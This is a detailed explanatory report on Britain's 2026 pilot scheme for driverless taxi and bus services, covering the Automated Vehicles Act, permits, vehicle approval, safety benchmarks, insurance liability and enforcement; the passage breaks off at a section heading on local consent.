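# Britain's pilot scheme for self-driving taxis and buses

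## What was announced in May 2026, and the law behind it

On 22 May 2026 the UK's Department for Transport (DfT) began taking applications from companies that want to carry passengers in Great Britain in vehicles with no human driver. The services may resemble taxis, buses or private hire vehicles (PHVs), licensed cars that passengers must book in advance, such as Ubers. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving for sustained periods, replaces the driver. Through this pilot scheme, DfT wants to learn from small deployments on ordinary roads while it writes the permanent rules, which it plans to bring into force in the second half of 2027.

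In its press release that day, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026), the department announced what it called a British first. It said passengers "could" book journeys later in the year through operators including Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software. It gave no launch date or number of vehicles. It also said that local bodies such as Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the capital's taxis and PHVs and franchises its buses, would have to agree to any service in their area.

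The companies quoted in the release described different plans. Uber's Sarfraz Maredia looked forward to "autonomous rides this year" in London. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, spoke of a "fully autonomous" service but named no year. Wayve's Sarah Gates promised a "supervised passenger service" in 2026, meaning one with a person at the wheel. The clearest commitment for 2026 was therefore to a service that did not depend on removing the driver. The Next Web's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reported that every car had a licensed driver on board when Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September.

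### With and without a safety driver

*Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, uses "trial" for a deployment with a safety driver and "pilot" for a deployment without one. A safety driver watches a vehicle under test and is ready to take control at once.

The distinction between a trial and a pilot depends more on what the person has to do than on where they sit. Trials follow a code of practice that DfT first published in 2019. It lets the driver or operator be outside the vehicle, provided they are ready, able and willing to resume control, so a car with an empty driver's seat may still be on trial. In a pilot, control-room staff may advise the ADS when it meets something it cannot resolve. But if the vehicle needs anyone to control it, or to watch it so that they can step in, DfT will not consider it for the pilot scheme.

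Legal responsibility also differs between trials and pilots. The driver in a trial is responsible for the vehicle as any motorist would be, so officials do not count it as "self-driving", however well the software performs. In a pilot, the people on board are only passengers. The Scottish Law Commission, in an early consultation on such services, described a vehicle with "no person in the vehicle with legal responsibility for its safety". Much of the law exists to settle who is responsible instead.

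Parliament used "trial" more loosely than the guidance does. Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Permits for automated passenger services* (2024), covers passenger services in vehicles that can travel autonomously and in vehicles "being used for a trial" to develop that ability. A company that keeps its safety driver can therefore apply for the new permit, so passengers cannot tell from the permit alone whether one will be on board.

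### Why the old licences fit badly

Until May, a company that wanted to carry paying passengers in an automated vehicle had to use one of the existing licensing systems, for taxis, private hire vehicles (PHVs) or public service vehicles (buses and coaches). These work tolerably well for a trial. Under PHV licensing, as The Next Web explains, a licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. This allows supervised robotaxis but rules out driverless ones.

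Removing the driver also blurs the categories. Simon Connick (2026), a senior DfT official, gave an example in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter to the London Assembly's transport committee. A car club supplies a car that the customer drives, while a private hire firm supplies a car and a driver. Connick wrote that if the car can take the customer to the destination by itself, that difference breaks down, and so does the basis for deciding which rules apply.

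The Law Commissions, which review the law of England and Wales and of Scotland, concluded that driverless services "may either be banned or entirely unregulated". The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Automated passenger services (APS) permitting scheme consultation* (2025) gave this as a reason for a separate permit. A careful company might find no licence it could lawfully hold, while a careless one might decide it needed none. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Automated Passenger Services (APS) permitting* (2025), an independent review of the government's case for new rules, describes the second danger as the risk of a "bad-faith operator" deploying vehicles without any licence.

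DfT considered the lighter remedy of updating the code of practice and encouraging operators to make more use of their existing licences. It rejected this because companies would be no clearer about their legal position. The Regulatory Policy Committee accepted that reasoning but found other parts of the case weaker. It wanted more explanation of how the gap in the law harmed passengers, since the department had focused mostly on operators.

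Parliament instead created the automated passenger services (APS) permit. Taxi, PHV and bus legislation does not apply to a service that holds a permit and keeps to its terms. Services can still use the older licensing routes, which is how Wayve's cars came to carry passengers on PHV licences. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), DfT's guidance for local authorities, warns that these older routes may be "difficult and cumbersome" for automated vehicles. The department expects that, once the 2024 Act is fully in force, passenger services with nobody in the driving seat will need a permit.

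### From the 2018 Act to the 2026 regulations

The first law behind the scheme, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, made insurers liable for accidents that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. It also required the transport secretary to keep a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances. The pilots rely on this listing until the newer Act's replacement for it takes effect. The 2018 Act did not create a licence for driverless passenger services.

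The Law Commissions started their review in the same year and made their recommendations in January 2022. The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* set out their proposal that the company behind a self-driving vehicle should be responsible for how it drives. They also proposed that a licensed operator should oversee journeys with nobody in the driving seat. The government introduced a Bill based on their work in November 2023, and it became the Automated Vehicles Act on 20 May 2024.

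Most of that Act has no effect until further regulations are made, and the timetable has changed. In 2024 ministers hoped to see cars on the road without safety drivers as soon as 2026. A year later DfT was giving the second half of 2027 as the date, according to Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027*, though it was also looking at options for short-term pilots. On 10 June 2025 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, announced that pilots would start in spring 2026. Officials describe this as an acceleration, which it was relative to the 2027 date, but it only returned a small-scale version to the schedule ministers had hoped for in 2024 and left the full system about a year behind.

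To meet the earlier date, DfT chose the quicker of two designs for the permit scheme. It put a few procedural matters in regulations, such as how long a permit can last and how officials may suspend or withdraw it, and left the rest to guidance. The other design would have put every requirement in regulations. Connick acknowledged in his letter that the regulations do not set out how to make or decide an application. DfT can revise guidance as it learns, without returning to Parliament, which is a real advantage in a pilot. But the main purpose of the scheme was to give companies clarity, and the Regulatory Policy Committee suggested that the department consider whether such a flexible approach would give them less of it.

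The public consultation ran from 21 July to 28 September 2025 and drew 169 responses. Individuals sent 84 of them, local authorities 25, and trade unions two, while the self-driving industry, insurers, and taxi, private hire and bus operators sent nine each, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). The government made only one change to the draft regulations in response, to allow wider sharing of information with emergency responders. Parliament had already settled the larger questions in the Act, and the department had said it was not reopening them. The department used the guidance to take up other suggestions.

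DfT published that guidance on 31 March 2026, more than three weeks before its reply to the consultation. The roads minister, Simon Lightwood, told the House of Commons in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) that he had laid the regulations before Parliament on 23 April. They came into force on 15 May, together with most of Part 5 of the Act. Under the procedure the government used, regulations take effect without a vote unless either House objects. The UK Parliament's record of the regulations' passage, *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026), shows that a Lords scrutiny committee drew them to the special attention of the House on 19 May, four days after they came into force and three days before applications opened.

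### Does the 2027 date still hold?

Full implementation will change who is responsible. An authorisation scheme will replace listing, and each authorised vehicle will have a named company responsible for how it drives. If nobody is in the driving seat, a separately licensed operator will have to deal with problems during the journey. During the pilots, the permit holder and its partners carry more of these duties.

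The official date is still the second half of 2027. The Next Web reported it in September 2026, and the government has announced no change since. It is less certain that DfT can meet this date, because much of the work was unfinished that summer. In late July, the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) noted that the government had yet to respond to a call for evidence that closed on 5 March. The call covered most of the regulatory system, including authorisation, data collection, cyber security, enforcement and the investigation of incidents. A consultation on the safety principles for judging vehicles stayed open until 9 September. DfT must turn all this into regulations and guidance, so the end of the 2027 window seems more likely than the start. The department's guidance for applicants gives the date as "late 2027".

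One smaller part of the Act does have a fixed start date. From 7 January 2027, companies may market a vehicle to the public using words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" only if the government has listed or authorised the vehicle.

A delay would not in itself stop the pilots, since the permit regulations have no expiry date tied to the rest of the Act. A shortage of evidence may be the more awkward problem. DfT brought the permits forward partly to learn from real services before finishing the permanent rules, and it promised a review before full implementation. That review will have less evidence to draw on if the first pilot starts late.

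### Who decides what

DfT makes the policy, largely through its Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. The transport secretary holds the legal powers, and two of the department's agencies do most of the assessing. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which already approves new vehicle types for the UK market, examines whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and lawfully. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which already enforces standards for lorries and buses, assesses the company and its service, asks for local consent, grants or refuses the permit, and monitors what happens afterwards.

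The division is not strict, because DVSA also checks the security of an operator's staff and control rooms before the vehicle is cleared. Still, it explains why TfL, which licenses every ordinary minicab in London, does not issue these permits. TfL is a consenting authority, meaning a local licensing or bus franchising body that must agree before a permit can be issued. Connick defended the national arrangement on grounds of consistency and expertise, and said there were no plans to change it.

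The announcement referred to services "across Great Britain", but the transport secretary's powers depend on the type of service. The transport secretary can grant permits for bus-like services in England, Scotland and Wales, but for taxi-like and PHV-like services only in England. Taxi-like and PHV-like services are devolved in Scotland and Wales, so a company that wanted to run robotaxis in Glasgow or Cardiff would have to apply to Scottish or Welsh ministers. The permit scheme does not extend to Northern Ireland.

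### The approvals in outline

A driverless passenger service needs several permissions, which *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day, describes as a "multi-layered approvals pathway". Most concern the vehicle, including the vehicle special order (VSO), which lets a vehicle use the roads although it breaks certain construction or use rules. DfT expects pilot vehicles to need a VSO partly because the ordinary rules forbid leaving a motor vehicle unattended. The permit is an additional requirement that applies only to services that carry passengers. VCA and DVSA can work on their parts at the same time.

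| Approval | What it settles | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval and registration | Whether the vehicle meets the usual technical standards and is on the national register | VCA for type approval; the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency for registration |
| Vehicle special order | Whether it may use the roads despite breaking particular rules, and on what conditions | VCA, on behalf of the transport secretary |
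| Listing under the 2018 Act | Whether it can safely and lawfully drive itself in at least some circumstances | The transport secretary |
| APS permit | Whether this company may carry passengers in these vehicles in this area | DVSA, on behalf of the transport secretary, with local consent where the Act requires it |

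## How a vehicle is cleared to drive itself, and who is liable

Suppose a company has fitted an ordinary electric car with cameras, other sensors and an automated driving system (ADS), and has tested it in a British city with a safety driver. According to *Automated Vehicles Trialling*, published by the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), a trial requires no permit or approval, and a company needs a Vehicle Special Order (VSO) only if it wants exemption from particular construction or lighting rules. Removing the safety driver involves a much longer process, because the VCA must then be satisfied with the software and the company as well as the car.

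### From first talks to listing

Before a company applies, DfT expects it to have "significant" discussions with VCA, DVSA and DfT's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. The company answers questions about the car, the ADS, the organisations that will support it, its commercial plans and the local bodies it has approached. Its application then describes where and when the cars will run, how the company has modified them, and the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places and conditions in which the ADS is designed to work. It also explains how staff will maintain the cars and assist them remotely. VCA may ask to see the system drive before it agrees to assess the application in full.

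The car also needs ordinary vehicle approval to show that it meets the technical standards for any vehicle of its kind. Type approval covers a whole model. It suits mass production because it involves extensive physical and destructive testing, according to DfT's *Code of Practice* for complex trials. Individual approval covers a single vehicle. A company that modifies a finished car may be able to use multi-stage approval, which builds on the manufacturer's existing approval.

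The Department for Transport warns applicants that vehicles designed only for self-driving, with no driver's seat or manual controls, are "unlikely to be approvable" because nobody has yet adapted the approval rules to them. That work is under way. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of an online catalogue of vehicle regulation documents, lists 92 proposed amendments across 88 UN vehicle regulations, with work on crashworthiness still unfinished. In Britain, *Approval Standards for AVs Non ADS Requirements overview report*, by the transport research company TRL, sets out draft vehicle categories and a six-step approval process. For now, companies that adapt existing cars have an advantage in the pilots over those that design driverless pods from scratch.

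Approval and registration do not by themselves allow a car to travel with nobody in charge. The expected obstacle is Regulation 107 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986, which prohibits leaving a vehicle unattended. The rule is meant to stop drivers walking away with the engine running, but a robotaxi with an empty driving seat can break it too. The company therefore applies for a Vehicle Special Order. It must identify each rule the car breaks, explain why compliance is impossible or impractical, and describe how it will keep the car safe instead.

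DfT does most of its safety assessment through this exemption. To be exempted from Regulation 107, the company must meet all the department's requirements for the vehicle, the safety case, the safety management system and the operator. This old rule about unattended vehicles is therefore officials' main legal means of controlling the new software until the rest of the 2024 Act provides one designed for the purpose.

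VCA can also attach conditions to a VSO to suit the deployment. The VSO authorises particular cars, identified by their registration or chassis numbers, so a company cannot enlarge its fleet just by buying more of the same model. The company must tell VCA before it makes certain changes to the hardware or software. VCA decides case by case which changes must be reported, which could matter a good deal to a developer that updates its software often. A company that breaks a condition can lose its VSO.

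Listing comes last because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a listed vehicle to be able to drive itself safely and to be legally allowed to do so on British roads. A car that needs a VSO does not meet the second condition until it has one. After listing, the registered keeper can have the car's registration record updated so that police officers who look it up can see that it can drive itself. The record does not show whether the car is allowed to do so on a particular street or in particular weather.

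### What the company has to show

Above all, the ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". DfT asks about risks from malfunctions, such as a camera failure, and from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as one that mistakes a person in a costume for a street sign. The ADS must also do the whole driving task, safely and lawfully, without anyone controlling or monitoring it.

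The company makes its argument in a safety case. It might claim that the car gives way properly at zebra crossings, support that claim with simulations, track tests and supervised driving, and explain why these cover the crossings the car will meet. The company also needs a safety management system, which is the set of procedures its staff use to find, assess and control risks throughout the pilot. A software change could make a sound safety case out of date, and staff are supposed to detect this through the management system.

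The car must also resist cyber attacks and electromagnetic interference, accept software updates securely, and record enough data for others to monitor its safety. If the company relied on simulation, it must show that the simulation was suitable. The operator must assess its computer systems against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, because an attacker who broke into a control room might reach many cars at once.

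#### Remote assistance

Control-room staff may help a car that gets stuck, but DfT requires the help to be "limited to advice only". For example, a worker might tell a car that it may go round a broken-down lorry, while the ADS still decides how and when to move. The company must show that its communications are fast and reliable enough for the help it plans to give, and that the car has a safe fallback if the connection drops.

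The boundary between advice and driving may be hard to draw in practice. In its advice on vetting staff, DfT asks companies to consider whether a worker can "exert control over vehicle functions", override safety systems or give tactical advice about the car's path. These powers go beyond ordinary advice, and a detailed instruction about a path comes close to steering. DfT may set extra requirements for workers with great influence over a vehicle, but it has published no test for when advice becomes driving. The distinction affects who is liable after a crash as well as the assessment.

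### Three checks, then regular reports

The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) examines the automated driving system in three ways. It audits the company's processes to see whether they can produce reliable evidence, including whether its simulations are credible. It then checks the evidence for each claim in the safety case. Finally, it runs its own spot tests on real roads, on a track and in simulation. Most of the evidence comes from the company seeking approval, and the spot tests are meant to validate it. They could expose a false claim but could not establish by themselves that the vehicle is safe.

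Officials assess cyber security and software updating in parallel. They also review how the operator runs its fleet, first on paper and then at its premises before the service starts. If a listed method does not suit a system, the company may propose another and explain why it is equivalent.

Once the cars are running, the company has to report safety events and cyber incidents as a condition of the VSO. Each reporting deadline starts when the company learns of the event.

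| What happened | First notice | Fuller report | Periodic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety event involving the ADS, such as a collision or traffic infraction | 24 hours | 30 days | Set for each pilot |
| A suspected or confirmed cyber attack on a vehicle, or a vulnerability | 72 hours | 30 days | Set for each pilot |
| A suspected or confirmed cyber attack on the operator | 72 hours | 30 days | None specified |

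DfT will specify the reportable safety events in each VSO and may accept a different but "materially equivalent" form of reporting. This spares companies from reporting on events that could not happen to their vehicles, but it may make pilots harder to compare. The University of Warwick's *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026) raises a similar concern about the permit regulations. In it, Siddartha Khastgir, who leads the university's research on safe autonomy, welcomes their provisions for sharing information but warns that operators would produce "an inconsistent evidence base" without a standard content and format. That would be a serious weakness because the scheme's purpose is to learn from small deployments.

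### The UN regulation behind the assessment

DfT took much of this approach from a UN regulation on automated driving systems that was still a draft when the department published its guidance in March 2026. Governments negotiated the regulation at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets common vehicle standards. It contains few strict pass-or-fail tests. It relies more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). It can therefore be used for very different vehicles, but much depends on the judgement of the national authority, which in Britain is VCA.

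The forum approved the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Another legal step remained, although several news reports treated the vote as final adoption. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that belong to the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the text will become UN Regulation No. 185 and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A country may also accept the regulation but choose not to apply it from that date. In early December 2026, VCA was therefore still assessing pilots by reference to a regulation that was not in force.

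The last revisions, made between April and June, mostly changed numbering, punctuation and cross-references, but two could affect an applicant. The negotiators amended the specifications for recording data and the requirements for fallback, which is what the vehicle does when the ADS cannot carry on as normal. DfT's guidance draws on the regulation's sections on data storage, so a company that designed its system around the March draft would need to check that system against the final text.

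At a meeting in May, a representative of the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road users". Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and participants put off the decision. Guidance on interpreting the regulation was still a draft, due for further discussion in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, supported the new rules but cautioned in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "definitive validation of this technology".

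### How to measure a competent and careful driver

The UN regulation and the British pilots both use careful and competent driving as their benchmark, but neither provides a way to measure it. DfT addressed the problem in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its June consultation on the safety principles that ministers will use to authorise vehicles under the 2024 Act. An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of the benchmark.

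People have disagreed for years about how high to set the safety standard. The Law Commissions considered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they could not agree on more than that, so the Commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed the "competent and careful driver" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

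DfT now proposes to keep careful and competent driving as the minimum standard. It argues that this is better than average, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A higher standard would go beyond the UN regulation and, in the department's view, delay the safety benefits. Critics reply that matching a good human driver is a modest standard for a machine that does not get tired. They have some backing from research by DG Cities, which found that promising more than careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support.

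DfT considered a numerical safety target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it because the pilots will be too small to produce statistically significant results. For illustration, suppose competent and careful drivers have one injury crash every million miles. A fleet that was exactly as safe would have a chance of about e^(−*m*) of having no such crash in *m* million miles, which falls to 5% when *m* is 3. The fleet would therefore need about three million miles without an injury crash before anyone could say with 95% confidence that it was safer than those drivers. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would take 600 days, longer than DfT's 18-month upper limit for an early permit. Comparing fatal crashes would take far longer because deaths are much rarer than injuries.

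The crash rate of human drivers is uncertain too. It differs between types of road, police records miss some collisions, and data problems in some police forces make local comparisons unreliable. DfT's draft principles call for comparisons with British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. That is a sensible description of a careful driver, but national statistics do not record how many miles such people drive, so nobody can look up their crash rate.

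One operator has compared its system with a model of an ideal driver who never gets tired or distracted. Researchers can use the model to estimate whether that driver would have avoided a particular crash, so they can learn from each crash without waiting for data from millions of miles of driving. The result depends on how quickly they assume the ideal driver notices and reacts.

DfT prefers to judge behaviour. DVSA, which runs the driving test, has worked with VCA to adapt its examiners' assessment framework into a set of "behavioural competencies" for automated vehicles. Officials intend to use these first on VSO applications, so they are the closest the pilots have to a working definition. The ten draft principles also focus on behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and taking care around vulnerable road users. The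 Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, which is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

One advantage of this approach is that officials can apply it before a car carries anyone. It also matches how ordinary people think about careful driving. In six workshops that DfT commissioned, participants tended to describe it by what the driver does and seldom by statistics. DfT also reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a competent and careful driver, the fleet will be equally safe and the roads will improve, but this does not necessarily follow. An examiner can infer a lot from a short drive because people who handle one junction well usually handle similar ones well. But software may fail where a person would not, and DfT acknowledges that automated vehicles may introduce different risks. The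 behavioural test seems a reasonable way to decide whether a small pilot can start, but showing that a large fleet is safe will also require crash data.

ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, called the draft principles a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final principles before the transport secretary can authorise any vehicle under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The pilots do not have to wait for that approval, because they rely on listing.

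### If the car injures someone

If a car that has passed all these checks turns across a cyclist's path and injures her, the 2018 Act makes the car's insurer liable. She can claim compensation without proving that a driver was negligent or that the software was defective, but she must show that the car at least partly caused the accident. A passenger hurt in the accident can claim in the same way.

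The insurer can reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame, as in other road accidents. For that calculation, the law treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's own fault. The insurer must also pay for her damaged bicycle, up to a legal limit that applies only to property damage, not to injury or death. The Act does not make the insurer liable for damage to the automated car itself.

If the company had failed to install an update it knew was critical to safety, the cyclist would still receive her money, and the insurer could then recover it from the company if the policy allowed. The insurer can also claim against anyone else who was liable to her, which might include the carmaker or the software developer. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains that such claims depend on existing common law and product liability rules. This leaves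 the insurer, rather than the injured cyclist, to argue the difficult technical question of fault with a software company.

These rights apply only if the car is listed under the Act and was driving itself at the time, which means operating in a mode where nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. If a remote worker had been steering, the cyclist would probably need to bring an ordinary negligence claim. An insurer might also argue that a car outside its ODD did need monitoring. DfT requires each operator's insurance to cover both third-party liability and the insurer's liability under the Act, which should make such disputes less likely to leave a victim unpaid.

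It is less clear who would face prosecution. The passenger is not driving, and the Department for Transport (DfT) writes in its guidance for the emergency services that liability "may fall to the piloting organisation" if no safety driver was controlling or overseeing the car, including where remote help did not amount to driving. It adds that investigators will have to establish this case by case. Anyone who takes manual control, such as a police officer moving the car out of the road, is liable for its movements until they hand it over. The police lead any criminal investigation and can keep the car and obtain its data under their existing powers, while DfT may separately investigate whether the VSO and permit should continue.

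The department had reason to say "may", because offences such as careless driving concern what a person does while driving, and here no person was driving. Prosecutors might instead use offences that companies can commit, such as those in health and safety law, but they would then have to prove something about how the company ran its operation, not merely that the car drove badly.

### If the car runs a red light

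Under DfT's guidance, the authorities should send a penalty charge notice to the registered keeper when an automated camera catches a pilot vehicle committing a moving vehicle offence, such as passing a red light. In most cases the keeper will be the company running the pilot. A police officer who wants to issue a ticket should follow their own force's procedures.

This works well enough for driving in a bus lane, a civil matter that councils can enforce against a vehicle's keeper. It works less well for running a red light, because the guidance defines a penalty charge notice as a civil penalty and running a red light is ordinarily a criminal offence. The police would usually write to the keeper to find out who was driving and then pursue that person, who could receive penalty points. A company that keeps a self-driving vehicle can expect to receive this letter, but it can truthfully answer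 that nobody was driving. The guidance does not explain what the police should do next, so it is uncertain whether anyone could be convicted.

The company must still report traffic infractions under the VSO, and officials can respond by withdrawing the VSO or by suspending, amending or withdrawing the permit. For a business with only a few cars and one permit, that threat is probably more serious than a fine.

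### What the full 2024 Act will change

The cyclist's claim would change little, because the insurer will still pay first. The main difference is that the regulator will be able to penalise bad driving without first finding a driver. It will be able to act against the company responsible for the vehicle, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", or against the licensed operator overseeing the journey. DfT's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, names VCA as the body that will authorise vehicles, so VCA's work on the pilots also prepares it for the permanent role.

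After a red-light offence, the transport secretary will be able to fine the self-driving entity or order it to take steps to make a repeat less likely. Regulations may link the maximum fine to turnover. A redress notice could also require the entity to compensate other road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". That might cover a bus company whose vehicles were stuck behind a stalled robotaxi. If the offence happened entirely because the licensed operator breached its duties, the regulator would have to pursue the operator instead.

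The regulator will be able to suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation after a single traffic infraction. One infraction will not prove that the vehicle has failed the self-driving test, which requires only an "acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law. If a vehicle runs a red light, the regulator will therefore have to decide whether the error was isolated or a sign of a fault across the fleet, since cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake.

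In privately owned cars, the Act will protect the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", from prosecution for how the car drives itself, with some exceptions. The new criminal risks fall mainly on companies and their managers, and several concern honesty about safety. A company will commit an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or fails to provide required information, unless it can show it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and someone then dies or is seriously injured in an incident of that kind. Senior managers who consent to or connive in the basic offence will also be guilty.

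These offences apply to self-driving entities and licensed operators, and neither will exist until that part of the Act takes effect. A pilot company that hid a known fault could lose its VSO and its permit, and might break more general laws against false statements, but it would not face these penalties.

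## How a passenger service gets a permit, and who can refuse it

A vehicle special order (VSO) and listing allow a car to drive itself on British roads, but they do not cover running a passenger service. For that, a company can apply to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) for an automated passenger services (APS) permit. DVSA looks at how the company will run the service and treat its passengers. A local body may be able to block the permit, depending on where the service will run and whether it is more like a taxi or a bus.

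### What the permit does

Under Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the permit exempts the company from taxi, private hire vehicle (PHV) and bus law only while it is providing the service in an area and a vehicle that the permit covers. If a robotaxi took a passenger outside its permitted area, the ordinary licensing laws would apply to that part of the journey, and the company would probably be breaking them.

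Each permit must state the area, the vehicles, the period and any conditions. Conditions may, for example, limit the service to certain hours or require the company to share data. Every permit must require the company to publish reports on its service, including how it protects passengers and meets the needs of older and disabled people.

### Can a permit cover a car with a safety driver?

Official documents give different impressions of whether a service with a safety driver can get a permit. In *Automated passenger service permits*, DfT tells local authorities that some permitted services will use self-driving vehicles and others will use safety drivers in trials. But in *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, the web page for starting an application, DVSA invites only companies that plan to carry passengers "without a safety driver".

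The Act supports the broader reading, because Part 5 covers vehicles on trial as well as those that can already travel autonomously. DVSA's page is narrower because it covers only the pilot scheme, but it doesn't limit the agency's powers under the Act. DVSA therefore has the power to grant a permit for a supervised service, even though its online form is not meant for one. A company that wanted such a permit would have to ask the agency directly.

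The Department for Transport mixes the two in its guidance for applicants. The guidance is for pilots, but its section on permits requires safety drivers on taxi-like and PHV-like services to hold a taxi or PHV driver's licence from any licensing area. That rule would be pointless if no permit holder could employ a safety driver.

A permit that covers a service both with and without a safety driver could be useful. One developer told the department in its consultation that deployments would start with a safety driver and later become fully autonomous, and asked for guidance on the change. For now, the simpler course is to start under private hire vehicle (PHV) licensing, as Uber and Wayve did in London, and get a permit before removing the driver.

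### What the applicant must prove

An applicant must be of good repute, meaning fit and proper to run a passenger service. DVSA may consider the applicant's experience in Britain or abroad, any criminal convictions, and whether a regulator has ever changed, suspended or withdrawn one of its licences. The applicant must also show that it has enough money available to run the service properly for as long as the permit lasts. It may use accounts, a certified bank balance or a financial guarantee as evidence, but DfT does not specify a minimum sum.

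The company submits an operational plan to show that it is competent. The plan describes the area, any routes and timetables, the vehicles, the insurance, staff training and how complaints will be handled. In it, the company must say where the vehicles will be parked and maintained, and whether those sites have planning permission. The plan also covers access for disabled passengers and how the service will fit in with local transport.

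A separate deployment safety plan covers the risks of carrying passengers, while VCA assesses the risks of driving. If a robotaxi stops in a tunnel because of a fault, for example, VCA will already have considered whether the car can stop safely. DVSA wants to know who will speak to the passengers, how they will get out, and how they will complete their journey. The plan must also cover passengers who need help and people who deliberately disrupt the service.

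Several companies may share the work, for example with one supplying the driving software, another the booking app and a third the cleaning. The permit holder remains responsible for the whole service and must explain how it will supervise the other companies. A significant change of contractor may require a change to the permit.

DVSA reads the documents, visits the company's sites and inspects the vehicles before the service starts. The tests of repute, finances, competence and passenger safety are in DfT guidance, not in Part 5 or the regulations. The Act provides only that the transport secretary "may" grant a permit, and the guidance explains how DVSA will use that discretion on the minister's behalf. DfT has not published a pass mark for any of the tests, so applicants will learn much about what is enough from the first few decisions.

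#### Reports to DVSA

After the service starts, the company must report critical incidents to DVSA within 24 hours of learning of them. These include collisions, injuries that need medical attention, vehicle fires, safeguarding incidents and dangerous events that could have hurt someone but did not. It must report less serious matters, such as parking tickets and suspensions of the service, "without unreasonable delay". It must also record how far its vehicles travel, including the miles they travel empty.

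Some of the permit's reporting requirements overlap with those under the VSO. If a robotaxi runs a red light, the company may have 24 hours to report it under the VSO but a less strict deadline under the permit. Technology companies asked the department to avoid this duplication. Some of it is defensible, because VCA wants to know whether the software is faulty and DVSA wants to know whether the company should keep its permit, but a single report could serve both.

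### Length, renewal and cost

The draft of *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) set a maximum permit length of five years, and the government later changed the draft only on information sharing. The Department for Transport (DfT) chose five years to match private hire vehicle operators' licences. During the pilots, it expects to grant permits for about 12 to 18 months. That shorter limit is not in the regulations, so DfT could lengthen permits without new legislation.

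In the Department for Transport's consultation, 71 of 136 respondents supported the five-year maximum for permits and 49 opposed it. Opponents most often wanted permits of up to a year because the technology is changing quickly. One private hire vehicle operator thought permits should have no end date, like licences for water and energy companies. A larger share of respondents, 86 of 137, supported shorter permits at the start.

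A company can apply for renewal from six months before its permit expires until two months before. This gives DVSA more than four years of evidence on a five-year permit, but a company with a 12-month permit must apply between the sixth and tenth months, when it may have little evidence to offer. A 12-month permit that started in January 2027 would come up for renewal in the second half of that year, when DfT plans to bring in the permanent system.

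If the company applies on time, its permit stays valid until DVSA decides, but never beyond five years in total. Some respondents pointed out that a slow decision at the end of a five-year permit could shut down a service that people relied on. DfT replied that companies should talk to local authorities well before they apply.

It is unclear whether a local authority could block a renewal. The regulation on renewals does not mention local consent. The Act requires consent before the transport secretary grants a permit, but elsewhere it refers to granting and renewing separately. Some respondents assumed that authorities would decide again at renewal. The question matters more for pilots than for later services because pilot permits are shorter and need renewing sooner.

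Applicants pay no fee during the pilots. DfT says it does not yet know what the scheme will cost to run, and it plans to consult on fees for the period after the full Act takes effect. Respondents opposed delaying fees by 58 to 51. A taxi trade journal objected that the first applicants would probably be multinationals competing with drivers and firms that do pay for their licences. Of the 17 local authorities that answered, 12 were opposed, mostly because they would receive no money for deciding whether to consent. Future fees may not solve that problem, since the Act's provision on setting them mentions only the national authority's costs.

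### How local consent works

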